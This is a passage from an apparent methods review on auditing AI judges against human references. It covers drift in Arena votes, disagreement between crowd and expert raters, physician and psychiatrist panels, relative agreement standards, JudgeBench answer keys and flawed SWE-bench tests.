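Users also change their minds about what counts as acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. It also rose for individual voters, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

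An audit can therefore combine votes for A or B from different months fairly safely, but not verdicts of "acceptable" or "bad". A judge that passed the same answers in 2023 and 2024 would seem to have become too lenient, although only the voters had changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the drift was about the same for all models, so they could remove most of it by measuring how votes on other unchanged models had shifted in the same month.

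Some votes are worthless. Chiang and colleagues tried to detect abnormal voters by statistically comparing each user's votes with everyone else's. They tested the method on 25 users who had typed nonsense or kept repeating themselves, and on 25 normal ones. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly. It missed the other 12 abnormal users, mostly because they behaved normally part of the time. Someone who wanted to promote a particular model could deliberately do the same to avoid detection.

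A few such votes may be enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a 2026 study in which removing a handful of votes changed which model came first. Companies can also improve their position without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes providers that tested several private versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. If ten equally good versions each have a margin of error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 8 points too strong on average. An auditor who compares a judge with the published ranking would then mark the judge wrong for ranking that model correctly.

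### Crowd raters beside experts

To test the votes, Chiang and colleagues also asked graduate students, whom they call experts, to rejudge a sample of Arena comparisons and check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. Voters agreed with an expert 73 to 83% of the time, and the two experts agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

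Nearly all of that gap comes from one pairing. In comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 2 13B, the experts agreed with each other on 90% of the items, and voters agreed with an expert on about 75%. In comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two rates were nearly equal, at 79% and 78%.

A larger gap appears when the task calls for training. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and several language models rated the support on 21 items, such as whether it validated the person's emotions. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts' middle rating and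 Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts' middle rating and the crowd.

The crowd was also more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 items. In one conversation the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged her to say more or showed understanding. Neither averaging the crowd's ratings nor giving the workers on one dataset an hour of training closed the gap.

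One result favors the crowd over the experts. For nine of the items, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of the nine, the crowd's ratings agreed with theirs more closely than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the people seeking support were both just being polite, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. That may be true, but for judging whether a reply made someone feel understood, that person's own rating is a better reference than an expert's, and by that standard the experts did badly.

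*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares labels from its three authors, who are PhD students in political science, with labels from 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. All of them labelled texts for 14 published studies, using the same written instructions. In the seven tasks with clearer categories, the authors' agreement with one another averaged 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles several raters. All but the oldest model agreed with the authors at between 0.47 and 0.64. The crowd workers again came last, agreeing with the authors clearly less than the models did in both the clear and the unclear tasks.

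Carelessness can't be the only reason, because pairs of crowd workers were about 10 percentage points more likely to give different labels to texts that had divided the authors than to other texts. The authors weren't specialists in all 14 subjects, so the study compares attentive readers with less attentive ones more than experts with laypeople.

Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* tested how raters judge answers with deliberate flaws. The raters gave better marks to answers with factual errors than to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. They included experts and language models as well as crowd workers, so the bias was not limited to laypeople. Factual errors are harder to notice than grammatical mistakes because a rater has to know the fact or look it up.

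### When the crowd's view is the one that counts

Visitors to Arena vote on answers to their own questions, unlike paid workers who rate other people's conversations. A visitor knows what she wanted, which no expert can find out from the prompt alone. If she asked for a birthday poem or a simpler explanation, there is little besides her own preference that could make one answer better, so the judge should predict her vote. These users are so numerous that their votes cover far more topics than any panel could, and careless votes largely cancel out.

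Collecting more votes doesn't correct for a taste that most voters share, or for an error that most of them can't see. A patient can tell whether an explanation of her medicine was clear, but usually not whether the dose was right. This may help explain why Zilinskas and colleagues found some of the strongest associations between bold text and votes in politics, law and health, where most people would struggle to check an answer, though the estimates for single topics are rough. The voters also don't represent users in general. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models.

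Like reward models trained on votes, general-purpose judges may share the crowd's tastes. Zheng and colleagues thought GPT-4 a promising judge because developers had already trained such models on human preferences. If so, high agreement with votes shows that the judge has learned what users like, which is useful to know if its job is to predict their preferences.

Votes are safest as a reference when someone has already checked that both answers in a pair are correct. Learners' votes can show which of the two Python answers helps them more, but a beginner cannot tell from reading both that A is slow.

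## Expert panels

An experienced engineer can tell that answer A is slow. Experts also notice faults that automatic checks miss, as when a software project's maintainers reject code that has passed all its tests. But a single expert can be careless or hold unusual views, so auditors often ask several and combine their ratings into one label. They must decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the ratings, and each decision can make the same judge look better or worse.

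### How a panel produces a label

An AI judge's measured agreement with experts can depend on which experts do the rating. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares "near-experts" on the topic of an AI-written research report with "deep experts", whose own field matches the topic more closely. The judge's scores correlated better with those of the near-experts, who were also more likely to defer to the model's verdict. An auditor who can't find deep experts and uses near-experts instead may therefore measure higher agreement with the judge.

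Next, someone writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria or a description of what each score means. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Physicians wrote the criteria, a second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of them. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal benchmark for which experts first set out a general framework for each type of task and then wrote criteria for the individual questions.

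With a rubric, all the experts answer the same questions, and readers can see why an answer failed. The standard also becomes the rubric writers' idea of a complete answer. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the *ClinConsensus* cases, a separate group of physicians found that these met only 34% of the criteria. The first group probably left out points that a colleague with time to list 30 criteria would include, rather than getting two thirds of the medicine wrong. A judge that applies such a rubric faithfully will favor thorough answers over the kind of reply a good doctor might give. All the criteria also count equally, so an answer loses as much for poor phrasing as for a dangerous omission.

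The experts then rate the answers separately, usually without knowing which model wrote them. Separate ratings show how much the experts disagree before they influence each other. Three experts rated the 1,600 machine-written news summaries in SummEval in two rounds, and could see each other's first scores in the second. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of them may have corrected mistakes and some may just have moved towards their colleagues' scores, either of which would raise alpha.

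Last, the auditor combines the ratings. A majority vote drops the minority's view. An average can be a score that nobody gave, such as 3 when one expert gave 2 and another gave 4. Adjudication lets experts correct each other, but the most senior or stubborn expert may decide the result.

Adjudication also hides how much the result depends on which experts are on the panel. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), two-physician panels reviewed 300 South African hospital cases. The two physicians studied each case separately, met to agree on a diagnosis, and then scored an AI model's diagnosis against their own. For 30 of the AI diagnoses, a second panel repeated the scoring, taking the first panel's diagnosis as correct. On scales from 1 to 5, the two panels gave the same score only 30 to 37% of the time.

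A consensus can also be wrong. One panel marked a diagnosis as dangerous because it left out tuberculosis, although tuberculosis was on the list. At least one AI judge had rated the diagnosis as safe, and the audit counted that rating as a severe error.

### When more experts help

If experts disagree because each makes random mistakes, averaging their ratings helps. Let ρ (rho) be the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The rest, 1 − ρ, is error. Averaging k raters keeps the real differences and divides the error by k, so the reliability becomes ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). This is usually written as the Spearman–Brown formula:

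reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, five raters reach a reliability of 0.56 and fifteen reach 0.79. A large enough panel of weak raters can thus produce a fairly stable label.

Dividing the error by k is correct only if the raters' errors are independent. If all fifteen learned the same outdated guideline, averaging their ratings doesn't reduce the mistake they share. In practice, researchers estimate ρ from how well raters agree, so the formula includes this shared mistake in the real differences between items.

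SummEval shows how much two reliable panels can disagree. Its three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same summaries on the same four qualities. For coherence, the experts' average ratings had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' had 0.83. Yet the two groups' average ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07 depending on the quality. Narayanan had a language model judge all the summaries and found that its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Either figure could truthfully be reported as the judge's correlation with human ratings.

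The crowd's ratings can't show which of the 16 summarization systems is best. Differences between systems explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article instead, and hiring more crowdworkers would only measure the same thing more precisely. The experts' ratings do distinguish between systems, but that doesn't prove the experts were right, and they had the advantage of seeing each other's scores.

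### Physicians on HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests chatbots on health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model decides whether an answer meets them. To check this grader, OpenAI asked physicians to make the same decisions. Physicians agreed with one another 55 to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at about the same rate.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. This implies more agreement than OpenAI's range, probably because the two calculations weight the labels differently. Since 77% of the decisions were "met", two physicians would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about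 0.37.

Physician identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in the labels, so hardly any physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Excluding the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained another 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% was at the level of the individual case.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat that remainder largely as disagreement, but it must also contain real differences in quality, because some answers meet a criterion and others don't. The statistical model has no separate term for these differences. The rate at which two raters differ gives a better estimate of disagreement's share. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half that rate, so it is about 0.11 here, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in the labels,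 which is still a lot for a reference.

Physicians rarely disagreed on clear cases (1.9% of those with a pass rate above 94%) but often disagreed on borderline ones (38.5% of those with a pass rate below half). Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same votes determine both the pass rate and the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas left a case's own votes out of its pass rate, the pattern was much weaker but remained.

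Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations with the source of any uncertainty. The disagreement rate was 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 28.0% where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, which made the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. For example, if a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may imagine a baby and another a ten-year-old.

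Surprisingly, real medical ambiguity made no difference to the disagreement rate, which was 13.4%. Perhaps physicians recognize open medical questions and agree on what a careful answer looks like. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore add the missing details to vague questions before hiring more physicians. Most of the disagreement will remain, because the tags explained only about 3% of it.

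In 94% of cases only two physicians voted, so when they disagreed there was no majority to follow. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement between physicians may come from inconsistency in each physician's own judgments. Such inconsistency can be large. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline slide again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

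### Three psychiatrists

The HealthBench physicians answered narrow yes-or-no questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists made broader judgments. They rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight scales from 1 to 5, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. After practising together and discussing the scales for 90 minutes, they rated the responses separately, without knowing which of four models had written each one. They later explained their approach in interviews.

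The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every scale. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which corresponds to ρ in the Spearman–Brown formula. It ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response stated the limits of AI, to 0.295, for active listening. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three ratings raised the range to between 0.22 and 0.56, as the formula predicts. Reaching 0.8 on the scale with the lowest agreement would take about 42 psychiatrists.

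The panel disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics. Ratings differed from the panel's average by about 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit disorder. Suicide and self-harm rank highest in the paper's summary, but responses that might reinforce hallucinations rank slightly above both in its table. These gaps are small on a five-point scale, but one would hope for the most agreement on suicide.

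The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists were applying different standards. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly generous if it couldn't. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. The third stressed that a chatbot has no information about a user's culture and circumstances, and wanted responses to state explicitly that they came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for stating the limits of AI. The first psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 on that scale, and the third gave 163 of those a 2.

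Averaging doesn't resolve such a difference. The mean of 4 and 2 is 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks is right, and adding more psychiatrists would mainly show how common each standard is in the profession. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help either, because someone would have to give up a defensible view and long discussions may just produce conformity.

A better rubric might help more than discussion. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They disagree about whether a response is acceptable if it doesn't say that it comes from an AI. That is a policy decision for whoever runs the chatbot, and it can then be added to the rubric. Questions such as how much warmth a suicidal user needs are harder to separate into what a response contains and what policy requires.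 For those, an auditor could keep the three ratings separate and treat the disagreement as part of the reference.

The study can't show how common such disagreement is. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study can't separate the influence of a school of thought from one person's habits. The psychiatrists gave their reasons after they had finished rating, all three had trained in the United States, and the rubric was new. It is also somewhat unclear how to read the harm scales, because the paper defines 5 as the best score on every scale but interprets the third psychiatrist's very high harm scores as a sign of greater concern. The three experts in the study of empathic conversations agreed far more, although their subject was similar. Jafari and colleagues claim only to have shown that trained experts can disagree this much after careful preparation, and their results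 support that.

### As well as experts agree with each other

When experts disagree, no judge can match them all. Many researchers therefore consider a judge good enough if it agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. OpenAI's HealthBench comparison uses this relative standard, as does *InsightPro* (2026), in which three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas. The average correlation was 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts. *InsightPro* cites this result as support for using the model as a judge.

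The standard is reasonable if the experts are good and the aim is to save their time. A hospital that would accept any of its specialists as a rater has little reason to reject a judge that behaves like another specialist.

Formal tests can also check whether a judge could replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) removes one human rater at a time and tests whether the judge is an adequate substitute, with some allowance for its lower cost. The judge passes if it is an adequate substitute for at least half of the raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to data in which different people rated different items. It draws, for example, three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by no more than 10%.

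Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that the judge will pass on another.

### When passing means little

The standard is easier to meet when experts agree less. In the test by Omar and colleagues, a judge that picks labels at random would cut a three-person panel's agreement, measured by alpha, to about a third of its original value. If the humans' alpha is 0.6, it falls to 0.2. That drop of 0.4 far exceeds the permitted 0.04, so the judge fails. If their alpha is 0.1, the drop is about 0.07 and the permitted drop is 0.09, so the same judge passes. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

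*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a judge in this position. Two human readers had a kappa of 0.17, and the judge agreed with the expert slightly better than that, so it passed by the relative standard. But the paper concludes that neither people nor models reliably converge on these labels, so the judge had only matched a very unreliable reader. Two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, and someone who compared only the models would have thought the labels quite dependable.

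For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare AI-written research reports. Each person compared one of ten pairs, so every pair had five verdicts. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 matched the majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

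Taken at face value, this is an excellent result for the judge. If one report in each pair really is better and everyone errs independently, 58% agreement between experts means each expert picks the better report 70% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). To agree with such experts 68% of the time, the judge would have to be right about 95% of the time.

But ten pairs are very few, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% agreement with the experts runs from 54% to 80%. At 54%, the judge would be right 60% of the time, which is worse than a typical expert. Values above 70% are impossible under these assumptions, because even a perfect judge would agree with these experts only 70% of the time. With two options, 58% agreement is a kappa of about 0.16, below the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend. Artiles and colleagues' result is compatible with a very good judge, but also with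 a judge and experts that all overrate well-presented reports.

The comparison can also be uneven if the judge is compared with the panel's combined rating while experts are compared with each other individually. A combined rating contains less random error than an individual one, so almost any rater will agree with it better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, comparing language models with the human coders' majority vote instead of with each coder separately raised alpha by 0.08 on average, even though the models' labels were the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's small lead over individual experts in the study of empathic conversations could come entirely from this effect, because the study compared it with the experts' median rating. A fair comparison compares the judge with each expert separately, or compares each expert with the combined rating of the others.

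An average over several qualities can hide a failure on the one that matters most. A judge that can assess whether an idea is novel and important, but not whether it is sound, could still do well on average. On *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other on five of six dimensions. The exception was soundness, which was also the hardest for the experts to agree on.

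### Four judges and two clinicians

Agreement figures also ignore the direction of errors, which can matter a great deal for safety. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations. A careful chatbot should then notice the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four language models judged whether the responses did so, and two independent clinicians rated 50 of the same responses without seeing the models' verdicts.

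| Rater | Responses passed | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% | – | 0.47 |
| More lenient clinician | 70% | 0.47 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 passed 17 responses that this clinician rejected, and rejected only one that the clinician passed. Even when all four judges passed a response, the stricter clinician rejected it as overconfident about a quarter of the time.

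Most of the gap disappears when the judges are compared with the more lenient clinician. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more generous than that clinician, and Grok 4.3 was slightly stricter. Whether the judges are too lenient depends largely on which clinician is right.

Grok 4.3 would pass the relative standard, since its kappa with the stricter clinician was 0.55 and the two clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.47. It passed nine responses that the stricter clinician rejected and rejected two that the stricter clinician passed. The more lenient clinician differed from the stricter one in almost the same way, passing eleven responses that the stricter one rejected and rejecting two that the stricter one passed. If the stricter clinician is right, Grok 4.3 and the more lenient clinician both approve too many overconfident answers, and Grok 4.3 would pass the audit because the more lenient clinician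 makes the same kind of mistake.

The sample is small, and the confidence intervals for these kappas overlap widely. The 50 responses came from 33 shortened conversations, and Afrasyab, a physician, judged that 14 of these were still answerable. Some of the others were requests for help with wording, where medical caution is irrelevant. On the 28 responses where he thought important clinical information was missing, the judges were even more lenient relative to the clinicians. The flawed items are therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, though he chose the subset himself. He was also a third rater, but the comparisons in the table don't use his ratings.

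AI judges can also be stricter than experts. The three that Rouillard and colleagues tested gave lower scores than the physician panels and rarely awarded a 5. They may have been stricter because they could compare each answer with the panel's own diagnosis, whereas Afrasyab's judges had only the conversation and a criterion. The averaged AI scores also had a higher rank correlation with the first panel's scores than the second panel's scores did, although the second panel scored only 30 diagnoses.

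The judges' strictness was fairly consistent, so Rouillard and colleagues could largely remove it by rescaling the scores to match the first panel's. An auditor can do this whenever a judge and a panel rank answers similarly but use the scale differently. But rescaling, like the correction for sensitivity and specificity, carries over the panel's own errors.

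## Answer keys, unit tests and other immediate checks

For some tasks, typically exam questions and bug fixes, an auditor can use an answer key or a program to check within seconds whether an answer is right, without a panel. These checks are easy to repeat and nearly always give the same result. Their faults come mostly from the people who wrote the key or the tests, who had to decide in advance what would count as right.

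### How JudgeBench works

An answer key is not enough for an audit, because the auditor also needs wrong answers that look right. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues got both kinds from one model. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked every answer. The researchers dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and built pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the rest. (The correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations also uses repeated answers from a single model.)

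If the two answers came from different models, a judge could often pick the right one from the stronger model's style. Taking both answers from one model removes most of that clue. It also selects hard questions, since a model that gets a question right only some of the time will probably have difficulty distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Tan and colleagues show a judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. The judge scores a point if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Contradictory picks and double ties count as errors. They put correctness before style, so a judge earns no point for picking a wrong answer because it is better written.

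The 350 pairs cover four domains. The last two columns show how two OpenAI models scored as judges when they wrote their own answer to each question first.

| Domain | Source of the questions | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | College-level exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 154 | 50.6% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning | Logic puzzles and similar tasks (LiveBench) | 98 | 54.1% | 89.8% |
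| Mathematics | Competition problems (LiveBench) | 56 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Coding | Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 42 | 59.5% | 100% |
| All | | 350 | 56.6% | 80.9% |

### Early scores near chance

With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. Most judges trained specially for the job did worse, and one scored 13%.

But 50% is the chance level only for a judge that guesses and then picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that guessed separately for each order would score 25%, because it has to be right both times, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0. GPT-4o therefore did better than guessing separately for each order, and the very low scores probably reflect position bias more than ignorance.

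The scoring rule also complicates comparisons with reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order can't affect it and its chance level is 50%. One reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9% as a judge. Tan and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra training, but part of it may exist only because answer order can't change a reward model's verdict.

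Judging was about as hard as solving. Four models also answered the questions themselves, and each model's overall accuracy was within seven percentage points of its accuracy as a judge. All four were better at judging maths answers than at solving the problems, but worse at judging code than at writing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. A judge that can't solve a problem is likely to fail where the model it judges fails, so an outside answer key helps most on hard questions.

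A judge's score also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for a second set of 270 pairs, its score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. An auditor who wants to rank several judges shouldn't build the pairs from the mistakes of one of them.

### Right answers and votes in 2026

Newer judges do far better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 17 sets of comparisons, including JudgeBench and Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences from Arena.

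The researchers measured how often each judge's own verdict matched the label. They also asked the judge 87 narrower questions, such as which answer was clearer or more detailed, and fitted a weighted formula that best predicted the labels in each set from its replies. On JudgeBench, Kimi-K3's own verdicts matched 93.5% of the labels, against 80.5% for the formula. The formula probably did much worse because clarity and detail are weak signs of which answer is right. On Arena-Expert the formula did slightly better than the verdicts, with 62.4% against 59.0%.

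The judges' own verdicts give very different pictures on the two sets:

| Judge | JudgeBench (right answers) | Arena-Expert (human preferences) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 48.1% | 48.8% |

Kimi-K3 and Llama 4 Scout look equally good as judges when checked against human preferences, but they are 34 points apart when checked against right answers. An auditor with only the preferences might choose Scout because it is smaller and cheaper to run, and would then have a judge that is wrong on four in ten pairs like those in JudgeBench.

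People's votes conflict, so Kimi-K3's 59.0% doesn't show that it is bad at predicting what people like. None of the 21 judges got above 66.4%, even with weights fitted to the preferences.

Kimi-K3's 93.5% is not directly comparable with the 2024 scores either. Cao and colleagues asked for the overall verdict in only one order, so random guessing would score 50%. If Kimi-K3 is equally accurate in the other order and never calls a tie, it would score between 87% and 93.5% under the old rule, depending on how many of its mistakes fall on the same pairs in both orders. There has still been real progress, since the highest kappa that Norman and colleagues found on the original 350 pairs was 0.88, or about 94% agreement.

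Kimi-K3 missed only 10 of the 154 test pairs, so three or four wrong labels among those 10 would account for a large part of its apparent error. Someone has to read the 10 pairs to find out whether the judge or the answer key is wrong in each case.

### When answer matching goes wrong

A program that marks answers typically looks for a phrase such as "The answer is" and compares what follows with the key, so it can mark a right answer wrong because of an unexpected format. This happened to some of GPT-4o's answers while Tan and colleagues were building JudgeBench. If such an answer is used as the wrong one in a pair, both answers are right, and a judge can earn the point only by noticing the format. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers as well, and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program. A language model therefore helped select the items but couldn't change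 their labels.

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 1.3 million answers to questions with an answer key and studied the ones that were hardest to mark. Many involve formulas. A program may reject 0.75 because the key has 3/4. Software that recognizes equal values fixes this, but it will also accept 6/8 when the question was to simplify 6/8. In other cases the key lists several acceptable answers, and a checker wrongly demands all of them.

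Language models also found these cases hard, even when given the answer key. GPT-4.1 marked 81.1% of the answers correctly on average, but only 66.6% of those in maths. A little over a third of the answers in the set are right, so a checker that rejected everything would score about 63%. These scores are a poor guide to ordinary marking, because the researchers had removed the easy cases and the models had to reply without reasoning first. A model that Liu and colleagues trained to check answers scored 90.8%.

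Questions can also be ambiguous, and answer keys can be wrong. Human annotators labelled such cases "invalid", along with answers that were cut off or repetitive. Invalid cases make up about 7% of the test set.

A right final answer can also rest on wrong reasoning. A student who "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Multiple-choice questions make such luck more common, and the knowledge questions in JudgeBench have up to ten options. If a model picks at random among ten options and answers ten times, the chance of at least one right answer is about 65%. The question then passes the filter, which requires both right and wrong answers. Both answers in the resulting pair are guesses, and a judge that finds no difference in their reasoning gets no credit.

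Checking every step would expose lucky guesses, but Liu and colleagues describe step-by-step checkers as unstable, costly and not clearly better as a source of reward in training. Labels for single steps also usually have to come from experts or other models, which loses the main advantage of an answer key. A key is a good reference for a judge that marks final answers, but a poor one for a judge that comments on students' working.

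### Tests that are too strict or too thin

Two correct programs can look different, so a checker has to run them. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI coding, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. Its change has to pass hidden tests, some of which check that the problem is solved and others that nothing else broke. Three engineers examined each problem before it entered the set.

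That screening missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too strict and rejected working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

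These are shares of the problems that o3 often failed, which are likely to include many flawed ones. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The share for the whole set could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362.

In one case of a strict test, a user of the tool pylint asked for type information to appear in its diagrams. The developer who made the change happened to create a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. Any solution that uses another name fails, even if its diagrams are correct. In another case, the developers fixed three faults at once. The task description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

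Tests that are too strict make a judge look too lenient, while tests that check too little make it look too strict. Suppose 60 of 100 patches (proposed changes to code) are good, and the tests wrongly reject 15 of the good patches and wrongly pass 4 of the 40 bad ones. A perfect judge passes exactly the 60 good patches. The tests label 51 patches as bad, including 15 of those good ones, so the judge appears to pass 29% of the bad patches. Its apparent sensitivity (the share of good patches it passes) is 92% instead of 100%, because it rejects the 4 bad patches that the tests passed.

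Another weakness of public tests is that models may have memorised them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's description and fix when given only its identification number. This makes the tests a less independent reference, because a judge that has memorised the official fix may prefer any patch that resembles it. The tests come from the same code change as the fix, so the judge can agree with them without analysing the patch.

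At the time, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

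The engineers chose thin tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Thin tests are easy to overlook because they produce no suspicious failures.

The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task because the tests check too little, because its solution happens to match an unstated detail, or because the fix was in its training data.

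### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Even perfect tests would show only that code works, and the people who maintain software want more than that. In March 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better.

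The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They decided whether they would merge it into the project's code or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also told them not to mind if a patch added no new tests.

To see how consistent such decisions are, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test pass rates, compared with 34.9 points without it.

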